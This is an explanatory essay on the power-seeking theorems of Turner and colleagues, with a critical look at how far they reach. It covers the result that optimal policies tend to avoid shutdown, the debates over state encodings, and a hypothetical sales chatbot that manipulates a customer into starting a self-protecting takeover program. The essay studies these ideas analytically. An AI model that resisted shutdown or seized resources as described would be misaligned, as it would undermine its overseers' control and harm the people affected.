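For example, the reward function that gives a reward of 1 in L and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of six members, one for each state that could hold the 1. With γ = 0.9, left is better for one member, which has the 1 in L, and right is better for four, which have it in the hub, A, B or C. If the 1 is in Start, the agent collects it before choosing, so both actions are equally good. If all six rewards are different, there are 720 ways to assign them. For γ close enough to 1, the optimal action is the one that leads to the terminal state with the highest reward, so left is optimal for 180 assignments and right for 540.

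The inequality can be proved by swapping two rewards. Suppose that γ is close to 1 and that left is strictly better under some reward function, so L has a higher reward than A, B or C. Exchanging the rewards of L and A gives A the highest reward, which makes right strictly better. Repeating the swap restores the original, so two different reward functions can't turn into the same one. Every member of the orbit that favors left therefore has its own partner that favors right, so at least as many members favor right as favor left. The other two states, B and C, turn a possible tie into a majority for right.

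Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each reward function in the orbit counts once, however unlikely anyone would be to choose it. They note that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice, so a majority of the orbit doesn't tell us the probability that a real system will behave in a certain way.

### When one set of futures contains a copy of another

The first main result holds for every discount factor. One set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. If the futures that begin with action a contain a copy of those that begin with a′, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most distributions over reward functions. This result assumes that the agent can't reach the states beyond either action by another route. Under a similar condition,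 a also seeks at least as much POWER as a′ for most distributions.

The small example doesn't quite meet the requirement. The agent gets to L in one step but needs two to get to A, so no relabeling turns the first row of the table into one of the others. If the designer adds a hallway between Start and L, swapping the hallway with the hub and L with A turns the left-hand future into a right-hand one, so the theorem applies for every γ. Without the hallway, going right is still more likely to be optimal under uniform rewards, as the formula showed, but this theorem doesn't explain why. Turner and colleagues accept that such exact symmetries are hard to satisfy.

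"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies the idea to a robot that moves through a room containing a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. Much ordinary carefulness therefore counts as "seeking power" in the technical sense.

### The long run

The second main result gives up the range of discount factors in return for a condition that more environments meet. When γ approaches 1, what the agent passes through on the way stops mattering, and an optimal policy maximizes average reward per step. All that counts is the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. Turner and colleagues call this a *recurrent state distribution*:

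$$\mathbf{d}^{\pi,s} = \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma).$$

In the example, if the agent goes left and γ = 0.99, Start's share is 0.01 and L's is 0.99. As γ approaches 1, L's share approaches 1. In that limit, an agent that alternates between two rooms forever has a share of one half in each.

Suppose that one set of these long-run behaviors contains a copy of another, and that neither set shares a state with any behavior outside both sets that could be uniquely best. The theorem is that, between the two sets, the larger one contains a best behavior for most reward functions. In the example, {A, B, C} contains a copy of {L}, because the extra steps that broke the symmetry before are not part of the long-run behaviors.

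A result about shutdown follows as a special case. Suppose an agent can remain forever in one state and could also reach at least one other state where it can remain forever. For most reward functions, some other long-run behavior is at least as good as staying in the first state. The agent may still enter that state if it can leave again. For example, optimal robots tend not to stay forever at one exact spot in a room, but they may well pass through it. An agent can't leave a terminal state, though, so it has to avoid that state altogether to end up anywhere else. If a model represents shutdown as a terminal state, optimal policies for average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

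Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but dropping its score. In one position, if the player goes left, a ghost will kill it, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run behaviors available. Under most reward functions over the possible screens, it is better not to go left, although very few of those functions resemble the real score.

The size of the majority depends on the environment. If an agent can choose to stay in shutdown or in any of ten other states, and all the rewards are different, then shutdown is best for one in eleven ways of assigning the rewards to the states. With 999,999 alternatives, it is best for one in a million. In general, however, the theorem guarantees only that the larger set is best for at least as many assignments as the smaller one. Turner and colleagues leave open whether the incentive is stronger in an environment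 with a million ways of making the copy than in one with a single way, although they expect stronger incentives in more complex environments.

### What the theorems assume about actions

As in the two-button model, the names of the actions don't matter. "Right" keeps options open only because of the states that follow it, which the modeler has to specify.

The theorems require finite sets of states and actions, so they don't cover the investor whose stock doubles forever. They also assume that reward depends only on the state. In Russell's toy model, pressing the button has a cost c, which the modeler would have to assign to a state that the agent enters by pressing.

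Adding an action that has the same effect as an existing one does not change a state's POWER. Turner and colleagues call such actions *equivalent*. Suppose the designer adds 98 buttons to Start that all do exactly what left does. Now 99 of the 100 buttons lead to L, but the table of possible futures has the same four rows. L still has a POWER of 1/2, the hub still has 3/4, and right is still optimal with probability ½ + γ/4. An agent that pressed buttons at random, however, would go left 99% of the time. Adding a button in the hub that led to a fourth terminal state would raise the hub's POWER to 4/5. Dividing an existing state into several can also change the number of possible futures, even if the agent gains no new ability.

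The most demanding assumption is that the agent always finds the right action. Under some policy, a person picks the winning lottery ticket, and POWER is calculated as if the person could find that policy. Turner and colleagues explore this problem with an environment that has 10<sup>10<sup>10</sup></sup> actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the starting state, half of the actions lead to a state on the left and half to a state on the right. From the left state, half lead to one terminal state and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to the first of three terminal states, one leads to the second, and all the others lead to the third.

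With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the right-hand state has a POWER of 3/4 and the left-hand state has 2/3. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two special actions. For that agent, the right-hand state offers only one outcome, worth 1/2 on average, so the left-hand state is better. Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Measured from the start, this version is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows everything except the two special actions, and 5/6 for one that knows everything. An agent can therefore gain power in this sense just by learning, without any change to its action space or the world.

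The result about POWER describes what an agent could do if it had already found a way to get resources, so it doesn't support the idea that an agent will find one in a huge action space.

### More POWER can be a detour

Optimal policies don't always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which going north leads to a state whose POWER approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, while going northeast leads to one whose POWER approaches 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions under the uniform distribution.

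These numbers come from a row of three rooms. The agent can stay in any room or move on to the next, but it can't go back. The north door opens into the first room and the northeast door into the second. An agent that enters by the north door can still reach all three rooms, so it has more POWER. But entering there is optimal only if the first room has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the agent wastes a step on the way to a better room. POWER is an average that includes how much the extra option is worth when it helps, while the probability of being optimal only counts how often it helps.

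A robot that can fetch coffee directly would gain options by earning money first, but it has no use for them. The theorems apply only when taking one path means giving up the other. Turner and colleagues think such choices are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions.

Reversible actions hardly affect POWER at all if the agent is patient. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, Turner and colleagues prove that

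$$\bigl|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\bigr| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, holding a resource now changes an agent's POWER by at most 0.01 if the agent can collect the resource or put it back in a single step at any time.

### From shutdown to resources

Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with the right symmetries, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most reward functions, and that a policy which maximizes average reward tends to avoid shutdown if shutdown is a terminal state. They go beyond this proof when they write that an intelligent agent in the real world would generally stop people from deactivating it "if physically possible". That qualification is necessary because every policy leads to shutdown if no action prevents it. The result about avoiding shutdown also depends on shutdown being terminal.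 If people usually repair a machine and start it again, being off is a state the agent passes through, and the result no longer applies directly.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures, by extrapolating from its theorems, that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents in the environment. Thorstad objects that the paper gives no extended argument for this step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about other agents.

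One can easily build a model in which the theorems imply that gathering resources is usually optimal. Suppose "right" means earning money, A, B and C are three things the agent could buy, and L is the only thing it can do without money. Earning money is then optimal with probability close to 3/4 for γ close to 1. But this follows from the layout, in which the agent needs money to reach three of the four outcomes. If it could reach A without money, earning money would be a detour whenever A gave the most reward.

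Showing that power-seeking harms others requires a further argument, because an MDP has one agent and treats everyone else as part of the transition function. POWER measures only what that agent can achieve. If the agent in the example earns its money by selling something people want, those people may be better off. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

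Turner and colleagues name further limits. The agent in the theorems sees the full state of the environment, whereas most real tasks hide part of it. Learned policies are rarely optimal, and irregular randomness in the environment can break the symmetries. AI designers also usually try to choose a good reward function, which counting over an orbit doesn't take into account. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems can't settle how hard this task is for engineers. The paper states that its results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

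### Turner's later assessment

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from the work. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he cited the paper as a reason to think that maximizing an objective is the wrong frame for producing the properties people want from a transformative AI system. In the summary of his thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that, since most agent goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest a deployed agent would very probably resist correction. He also extended the theorems from optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures. Saying "very probably" means treating a count of reward functions as a probability distribution over the agents people will build. The 2021 paper had already urged caution about that step.

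Turner came to doubt the link to trained agents for a different reason. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that trained agents don't generally aim at reward, whereas the theorems describe policies that achieve as much of it as possible. If training doesn't produce such policies, the proportion of reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown is little guide to how often trained agents will avoid it. Turner now thinks the 2021 paper relies heavily on the mistake of treating reward as the target, and that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment. He still values the mathematics, and finds the theorems interesting for agents that choose using an internal utility function over outcomes, which need not match the reward function used in training.

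In a later essay, *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner complains that the everyday meanings of technical terms such as "power-seeking", "optimal" and "reward" mislead researchers. In the discussion below the essay, he estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games". His complaint also covers "discount rate", a term that bears directly on the theorems. In training, γ is a number that engineers put into a learning algorithm. Reading a γ close to 1 as the trained agent's patience assumes that the agent evaluates its own plans with the same number, which training may not bring about.

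One commenter there agrees that the terms are suggestive but denies that the main arguments for AI risk depend on them, since a careful writer can replace "reward" with a neutral description and keep the argument. This is easy to do in the theorems, because R can stand for whatever an agent actually maximizes without changing any of the proofs. But the theorems then no longer provide a reason to think that a particular training process produces an agent that maximizes such a quantity.

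There is still a case for studying optimal policies, because some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, provably converge to them under ideal conditions, and engineers generally try to bring systems closer to the optimum. If a design would be dangerous at the optimum, anyone who considers it safe in practice should be able to explain what stops training from reaching it.

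## Can a different choice of states and actions remove the result?

In the example with one terminal state on the left and three on the right, going right is optimal with probability 3/4 when γ is close to 1. This number comes from counting terminal states, so it depends on what the modeler counts as one state. Suppose nine buttons on the left all lead to L. The eight extra buttons make no difference as long as L is a single state. But if the modeler has the state also record which button the agent pressed, L becomes nine terminal states, each with its own reward. All twelve terminal states are then equally likely to have the highest reward, and only three of them are on the right, so the probability that going right is optimal falls to 1/4.

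With *k* versions of L, the probability is

$$P(\text{right is optimal}) = \frac{3}{3+k},$$

or about three in a million if *k* is a million. If the modeler also splits A, B and C into nine versions each, right leads to 27 of the 36 terminal states and the probability is 3/4 again.

Splitting L favors left only if the agent can choose which version it gets. Suppose instead there is one left button and chance picks among the nine versions. Going left is then worth the average of nine rewards, Y. Left is optimal only if all three rewards on the right are below Y, which has probability Y³ when rewards are uniform. The average of Y³ is 1/8 + 1/72, so right is optimal with probability 31/36, or about 86%. An average of nine rewards is rarely very high, so in this case splitting L makes right more likely to be optimal than before.

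### Who decides what counts as a state?

A commenter named Ofer raised this problem with Turner. In his example, a student keeps a blog that nobody reads and records every action in it. If the modeler includes the blog in the state, two courses of action that would otherwise lead to the same state lead to different ones, because the blog differs. Ofer concluded that POWER depends on arbitrary choices in the model's design.

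Turner replied in an essay, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, that he used to accept this objection but now thinks it is wrong. He again uses the example of Pac-Man without its score. When γ is close to 1, most reward functions favor avoiding the single terminal state that follows being caught by the red ghost. A skeptic could claim that this "game over" state is really five googolplex different states (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros), and most reward functions would then favor dying immediately.

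Turner answers that this is a false claim about a particular piece of software. The agent's interface encodes states as, say, game screens and actions as numbers. If what the agent sees next depends only on the present screen and the latest action, these encodings and the game's rules determine the whole MDP except for the rewards. The five googolplex states exist only if the agent's input distinguishes between them, which anyone can check by looking at the program. Turner agrees that if they did exist, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

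Another commenter, whom Turner calls Adam, accepted most of this but said it only moves the subjective choice to the interface. Someone could describe Pac-Man with just three states: the start, the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival and death then lead to one terminal state each, so avoiding the ghost is optimal for only half of reward functions. Adam didn't think this freedom matters much in practice. An agent needs enough states and actions to play well, which rules out his three-state game, and engineers want models simple enough to use, which rules out Ofer's blog. He expected the models between these extremes to agree on which actions seek power.

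Turner replied that he doesn't need one correct interface. To predict what optimal agents will do, he would start from how the environment works, consider the encodings people might give the agent, assign a distribution over reward functions to each encoding, and then see what the theorems imply. He finds it plausible that the choice of encoding would rarely change the prediction much, but he doesn't claim this.

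Turner is right that critics can't redraw the states of an existing system however they like. But when nobody has built the system yet, the encodings are a guess about what engineers will do, and the split in L shows how much a wrong guess can matter. Even in Pac-Man, Turner assumes that the "game over" screen shows where everything stood when the player died. If the game cut to a black screen instead, all the different deaths would lead to the same state.

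### A chatbot that can always write more

Ofer's next example is a sales chatbot. Each episode is one conversation with a customer, and the state is all the text that either has written. At each turn the chatbot sends one of *b* possible strings. Suppose the conversation lasts *T* turns and the text so far fully determines the customer's reply. Two different sequences of strings can't lead to the same state, because the state contains the strings. The state graph is therefore a *regular tree*, in which every state before the last turn has exactly *b* successors and only one path leads to each state.

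Now draw the reward of each state independently from the same continuous distribution. If the successors of state s are s₁ to s<sub>b</sub>, its optimal value is

$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{i=1,\dots,b} V^*(s_i).$$

A finished conversation is a terminal state with value R/(1 − γ), so the values of all finished conversations come from one distribution. One turn earlier, each state's value combines its own reward with the best of *b* such values, so these values also share one distribution. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn. POWER averages V* − R, so any two states at the same depth have equal POWER.

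The values of the *b* possible first strings are also independent, because no state lies below more than one of them. Since these values all come from the same distribution, each string has probability 1/*b* of being the best, whether it is an insult or a greeting.

If a chatbot chooses between two strings on each of three turns and rewards are uniform, POWER for γ close to 1 is 8/9 at the start, 4/5 after one string, 2/3 after two and 1/2 at the end. Ofer describes POWER as equal in all states, which is exactly true only if the tree never ends. But the decline in POWER doesn't favor either string, because both take the chatbot down one level, to states with equal POWER.

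The conclusion holds even if the rewards aren't independent. Swapping everything below one first string with everything below another leaves the tree unchanged, so the swapping argument that Turner and colleagues use works in both directions. Exactly as many members of each orbit therefore favor one string as the other.

The result depends partly on whether the state includes messages that the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. The chatbot can write the same strings in either case. If the conversation stops when the customer leaves, a string that drives them away leads to a terminal state. Suppose a conversation has up to ten turns, with two possible strings per turn. One of the first two strings makes the customer leave, and otherwise the customer stays to the end. The other first string then leads to 2⁹, or 512, finished conversations, so it is optimal with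 probability 512/513 when γ is close to 1.

The other detail is the assumption that replies are certain. Suppose that one turn remains and the chatbot has three strings, two with a predictable reply and one that the customer answers by flipping a coin. The third string is worth the average of two rewards, so its value is seldom extreme. With uniform rewards, it is best with probability 7/24, slightly less than 1/3. Optimal policies would therefore tend slightly to prefer predictable replies, but this preference is unrelated to resources.

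### Why the tree contains no power to gain

Turner's explanation is that nothing in the regular tree can expand or restrict what the chatbot may write. It always has *b* strings to choose from at the next turn, and each leads to a new state. The chatbot can therefore choose its path through the tree, but it can't gain or lose power. Money and computers don't appear in the state, and they don't affect which state comes next.

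He adds that two models with the same structure have optimal policies with the same tendencies, however their states are labeled. A modeler could label each text with a full description of the world after the chatbot has written it. As long as the graph is the same tree, most reward functions still won't favor texts whose labels describe a conquered world. He thinks people expect otherwise because a complicated model with many people in it reminds them of the usual stories about power.

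This matters for real language models, whose input is usually the text so far, including their own words. If the agent's encodings determine the formal model, as Turner argues, a conversation that nobody can cut short is close to a regular tree. The theorems then give no reason to expect that an optimal language model would or wouldn't seek power.

### One goal instead of most goals

Ofer thinks such a chatbot could still have a strong reason to seize resources if its reward is the money that the customer pays, possibly over a long period. He also proposes a state that lists the position of every atom in a world like Earth. He avoids the problems of embedded agency by supposing that the chatbot's strings simply appear in this world at each step. If the strings always leave some physical trace, no two sequences of them lead to the same state, and the graph is still a regular tree.

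Suppose there is a string that manipulates the customer into starting a program that takes over most of the computers on the internet and protects itself from interference. The program could create enormous payments or change the memory that records them. Ofer argues that every optimal policy would then either use a string like this one or earn at least as much in some other way.

Suppose honest selling earns $100 in each of 100 exchanges, while the takeover earns nothing for the first ten exchanges and $1,000 in each of the other ninety. Without discounting, honesty earns $10,000 and the takeover earns $90,000. With a discount factor of γ = 0.7, honesty is worth about $333 and the takeover about $94, so a chatbot that discounts this heavily sells honestly. The state graph is the same in both cases, and independently drawn rewards would favor neither plan.

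Turner objects that this is one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. He also calls Ofer's conditional statement vacuous, since for any string, an optimal policy either uses it or does at least as well without it. He then asks how people could threaten an agent whose strings appear no matter what people do. Ofer answers that people could stop the process that a string set in motion. A bank might notice the strange payments and shut down the compromised system. The chatbot would still produce strings but would lose the income.

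The last answer shows why the number of available strings is a poor measure of what the chatbot can accomplish. After the bank acts, the chatbot has as many strings and future states as before, but possibly none of those states contains much money. The important questions for a chatbot built to maximize payments are whether a string like the one Ofer describes exists and whether training would find it. A count over all reward functions doesn't answer either question, and neither does Ofer's argument, because he assumes that the string exists.

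His reward also gives the same score to every arrangement of atoms in which the customer has paid the same amount, which a randomly drawn reward almost never does. When each arrangement's score is drawn independently, two worlds that differ by one atom get unrelated scores. People usually describe goals for a system in terms of a few features of the world, such as sales or finished products, and ignore almost everything else.

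### Adding a log of actions

Ofer turned the blog into a general construction. It starts with any MDP in which every state has the same number of actions, and adds to the state a log that lists every action so far and influences nothing. Each sequence of actions then leads to its own state, so the graph becomes a regular tree and no first action is favored when rewards are independent. Ofer considers it absurd that a log nobody uses could make instrumental convergence disappear.

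The one-against-three example shows what happens. Let the agent press a button twice. The first press is left or right, and for the second there are three buttons. In the hub they lead to A, B and C, while in L all three do nothing. Now let the state record both presses. There are six final states, three on each side, since the model now distinguishes three versions of being in L. For γ close to 1:

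| States | Rewards | Probability that right is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| No log | Independent for each state | 3/4 |
| With log | Carried over from the original states, so all versions of L have the same reward | 3/4 |
| With log | Independent for each combination of state and log | 1/2 |

Turner accepts the construction and points to the difference between the last two rows. If the rewards carry over from the original model, the tendency survives the addition of the log. If the rewards are spread independently over the logged states, the tendency disappears, and Turner thinks it should, because rewards of that kind can favor any behavior. For example, a designer can make a particular sequence of actions optimal by giving a reward of 1 when the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. Turner takes this point from his coauthor Rohin Shah, who observed that even a robot that constantly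 twitches maximizes some utility function over histories. Turner says it is harder to make an optimal Pac-Man begin by circling the level counterclockwise when rewards depend only on the screen.

Ofer asks what makes the log special, since a security camera's recording of the robot's room could serve the same purpose if the recording is part of the state. Turner answers that the camera stops recording choices once the robot is destroyed, whereas the log continues to record them as if by magic. Ofer replies with a case in which the robot's arms are sealed in a small box. The robot can't affect anything outside the box, so it is almost as powerless as if it were destroyed, but its movements still leave traces inside.

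He also says the argument works without an explicit log whenever an observer could work out the complete history of actions from the present state. This holds in any deterministic world whose laws can be run backward, except where two actions have exactly the same effect. A sufficiently detailed physical state might therefore record past actions even if nobody designed it to. Turner later agreed that such a world is essentially equivalent to one with a log if the agent observes all of it, but noted that the argument can fail if part of the world is hidden.

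Turner has also calculated how much depends on what the goals are about. In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white picture and must flip one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on the first step, it "dies" and nothing it does afterward changes the picture. With four pixels, one can compare dying with flipping the second pixel instead:

| What goals can depend on | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after flipping the second pixel | Share of each orbit for which surviving is at least as good |
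|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence of actions and pictures | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | No tendency either way |
| The sequence of pictures | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹, or more |
| The last picture, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 8 | 8/9 or more |

(Turner counts 16 possible final pictures, but a fixed number of flips can produce only 8 of them.) The world and the agent's four actions are the same in every row. The tendency ranges from none to overwhelming, depending only on which differences between futures a goal can take into account.

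### When some states allow more actions

The log removes the tendency only if every state offers the same number of actions. In chess, the number of legal moves varies from position to position. Programmers have given a chess program a random score for every position, so that its evaluation contains no knowledge of the game. When versions of the program played each other, those that searched more moves ahead consistently won. They seemed to choose moves that gave their pieces more freedom, because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain an extreme score.

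Recording all the moves wouldn't remove this effect, since a position with more legal moves still leads to more possible futures. But a modeler can describe the same game with a fixed set of buttons, where the extra buttons repeat legal moves in positions with few of them. If the state then records which button the program pressed, every position has the same number of successors, and the effect disappears for independent rewards. Both descriptions allow exactly the same games of chess, so here the choice of action space does change the result, when combined with a choice about what the state records and what the rewards may depend on.

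So the result depends jointly on the interface, the way the world responds, and the distribution of goals. Turner shows that a critic of a particular system has to say which of these they dispute, and can't just imagine more states. Ofer shows that choosing independent rewards isn't as neutral as it looks, because the implications of that choice change when the state includes details nobody cares about.

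### Are simple goals more likely to favor power?

Ofer proposes weighting each reward function by the probability that someone will build an AI system that pursues it. He expects this distribution to favor simple goals, those that a short program can compute. Turner replies that POWER can be calculated for any distribution. He expects instrumental convergence to show up in practice because the goals people give agents have a lot of structure. Earlier in the discussion, however, he doubted that a preference for simple goals would produce instrumental convergence in the string-writing model.

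A preference for simplicity makes most log-based goals unlikely. An arbitrary sequence of 50 presses on four buttons takes about 100 bits to write down, so a goal that rewards exactly that sequence gets a weight of about 2<sup>−100</sup>. But some log-based goals are very short rules, such as "always press the first button". Turner points out that there are many simple goals of this kind, while Ofer replies that they are few compared with all log-based goals. Neither calculates the total weight of the simple ones.

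Turner did try to prove a related result for environments that have the symmetries his theorems require. A program that computes a reward function under which seeking power isn't optimal can be turned into one under which it is, by adding instructions that swap some of the states. If these instructions take *K* bits, then up to a constant factor

$$P(\text{power-seeking is optimal}) \;\ge\; 2^{-K}\, P(\text{power-seeking is not optimal}).$$

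He first described *K* as a constant that doesn't depend on the environment. He later corrected this, because the instructions need a description of the environment to find the right swap. With *K* = 15 the factor is 1/32,768, and with *K* = 100 it is about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. A realistic environment would take far more than 100 bits to describe.

The true probability could be much higher than this bound, because many swaps may work and some power-seeking goals are simple without being rearranged versions of other goals. The probability also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, since some languages can express harmless goals especially briefly. The bound is so low that nearly all simple goals could favor power, or almost none. Turner and Ofer both expect that realistic goals would often favor gaining power, but neither has proved it.

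## Do the results extend to imperfect agents and to resources?

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent that always finds the best course of action, and Turner and Ofer mostly argued under that assumption. Trained systems overlook good options and often choose partly at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition on how an agent's choices change when someone changes its target.

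### Retargetability in place of optimality

They write p(X|θ) for the probability that the outcome an agent brings about belongs to the set X, given a parameter θ. The parameter is often a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but it can be anything that steers the decision, such as the reward function that engineers feed into a training run. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if a single rearrangement φ turns every parameter that favors A into one that favors B:

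$$p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p(B \mid \varphi\cdot\theta) > p(A \mid \varphi\cdot\theta).$$

If there are n such rearrangements and their results never coincide, each parameter that favors A has n counterparts of its own that favor B, so in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favor B as favor A. This is the swapping argument from the 2021 paper, but it no longer requires an optimal policy. It also settles that paper's open question of whether more options make the tendency stronger. For an optimal agent, if the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, the ratio is at least n to 1.

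Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the condition with a version of Pac-Man in which going left means death and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. A utility maximizer is retargetable because swapping the utilities of death and the cherry swaps its choice between them. An agent that always picks the worst outcome is retargetable for the same reason. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random meets the condition trivially, since it never favors death over the two fruits together. An agent that always picks death does not meet the condition, because changing its parameters never changes its choice.

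An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves the result for several other kinds of agent, including *satisficers*, which pick at random among all outcomes above some threshold, and agents that choose outcomes by softmax. More generally, the result holds for any procedure that chooses based only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes.

The resulting tendency can be slight. Suppose death, the cherry and the apple have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer accepts anything worth at least 3. If death is worth 0, as it is in two of the six orders, the agent always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. Survival is never less likely than death, which is enough for the theorem.

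Moving from optimal agents to retargetable procedures partly answers Turner's own worry that trained agents don't aim at reward, because the theorem doesn't require them to. The parameter θ can be the reward function used in training, and p can describe what the trained agents do. The theorem still requires that rearranging the reward function redirects the agents in the right way, which depends on the training method.

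### The analysis of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning programs because it rarely gives a reward. They analyze it theoretically and train no agents.

They begin with the first move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. A program tries out first moves, records the reward for each, and settles on the best one it has found. They prove that in every orbit, at least four times as many reward functions lead the program to some other move as lead it to "down". The proof assumes that the program explores enough. If it explores on 20% of 100 trials, the chance that it never tries the best move is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

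Turner and Tadepalli next let the reward depend only on the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. A player who leaves the first room can reach far more screens than one who stays, since the score, the inventory and the scenery can all differ. If there are n times as many, then at least n times as many reward functions in each orbit lead a maximizer to leave as to stay. They don't count the screens, so they can't say how large n is.

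Engineers wouldn't normally assign a separate reward to every screen, so a third version gives a fixed reward for each item the player holds at the end. Four weights then determine the reward function. Inside the first room, the player can finish with a key or with nothing. Outside it, the player can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The guaranteed ratio falls to three to one, a drop like the one in Turner's example of the flipped pixels.

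Turner and Tadepalli argue less formally about learning algorithms. DQN, an early deep-learning system for Atari games, scored zero on this game in published tests, and they infer that it never reached the first key. If so, changing the weights on items can't change what DQN learns, so nobody can retarget it to leave the first room. They then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, and argue that swapping the weights on the key and the sword would make it leave the first room instead of staying. But their list of what this algorithm could hold at the end includes a key and a sword together. When both weights are positive, that is worth more than a key alone, so a competent maximizer would leave the room without any swap.

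They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the game, to be even more retargetable, and speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable. If so, sufficiently advanced training would tend to produce agents that seek power over people. That last step rests on an analogy between a game and the world. They say the results don't prove that anyone will build such agents. They also don't see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

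### Random destinations and random button presses

One of the exceptions they list is an agent that people can retarget over actions but not over final outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five buttons and will die unless its first move is "down". A procedure retargetable over actions tends to press one of the other four buttons, which kills the player. A procedure with the same five buttons but retargetable over outcomes tends to press "down", because most outcomes require the player to be alive.

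The example with one outcome, L, on the left and three, A, B and C, on the right shows how much this matters. Give one of the four a utility of 1 and the others 0, and let the agent choose among the final outcomes by softmax, with a temperature T that sets how random the choice is:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{u(A)/T}+e^{u(B)/T}+e^{u(C)/T}}{e^{u(L)/T}+e^{u(A)/T}+e^{u(B)/T}+e^{u(C)/T}}.$$

At T = 1, the probability of going right is 3/(e + 3), or about 0.525, when L is the favorite, and (e + 2)/(e + 3), or about 0.825, when the favorite is on the right. The agent goes right more often than not even when L is its favorite, because its preference for L is only mild and there are three other outcomes on the right. Below a temperature of about 0.91, it usually goes left when L is the favorite, and at T = 0.1 it almost always does.

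Now let the agent choose between the two first moves instead. If it picks one at random, it goes right half the time, whatever its utilities. If it uses softmax and scores each move by the best outcome that move allows, the result lies between the two extremes:

| How the agent chooses | P(right) if L is the favorite | P(right) if A, B or C is the favorite | Average over the four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
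| Takes the best outcome | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Softmax over outcomes, T = 1 | 52.5% | 82.5% | 75% |
| Picks an outcome at random | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Softmax over first moves, T = 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 61.6% |
| Picks a first move at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Turner and Tadepalli make the same distinction in a footnote, comparing it to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. Their random agent in the analysis of final screens is like the driver with a random destination. It picks a final screen at random and then follows a policy that produces it, which takes a great deal of skill. Pressing buttons at random does not favor the side with more outcomes in this way.

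A neural-network policy picks one primitive action at a time, so the results for agents that choose among outcomes apply to it only to the extent that training has made the probabilities of its actions reflect the outcomes of those actions.

### POWER computed on grids

Researchers have also computed POWER directly for an agent that can stay put or step to a neighboring cell on a grid. They drew a random reward between 0 and 1 for every cell, found the optimal policy, and averaged the results over many draws.

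For a very short-sighted agent, only the next cell matters, so POWER is about n/(n + 1), where n is the number of cells it can choose from. On a 3-by-3 grid, POWER is about 3/4 in a corner, 4/5 in the middle of an edge and 5/6 in the center. In a maze, by the same formula, it is about 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 where three corridors meet. The computed maps for γ = 0.01 show this order. At γ = 0.99, the highest values move from the many junctions to a few cells near the middle of the whole maze, because a patient agent benefits from being close to everything. A larger grid of 220 cells gave the same pattern.

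The maps make the contrast look greater than it is, because each one spreads its full range of colors over whatever differences exist. The agent can undo every move, so Turner and colleagues' bound implies that the POWER of neighboring cells differs by at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, every cell of the 3-by-3 grid approaches a POWER of 9/10.

The researchers also ran computations with two agents on the same grid, one representing a human and the other a dominant AI system. On average, the two agents came to value positions in opposing ways, even when their final goals didn't conflict. This bears on the conjecture that power-seeking comes at other agents' expense, but the researchers limit the finding to the settings they examined.

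These computations are about positions. The agent plays optimally, and the single-agent maps have no money, energy or tools for it to hold, so the computations don't test imperfect learners or the gathering of resources.

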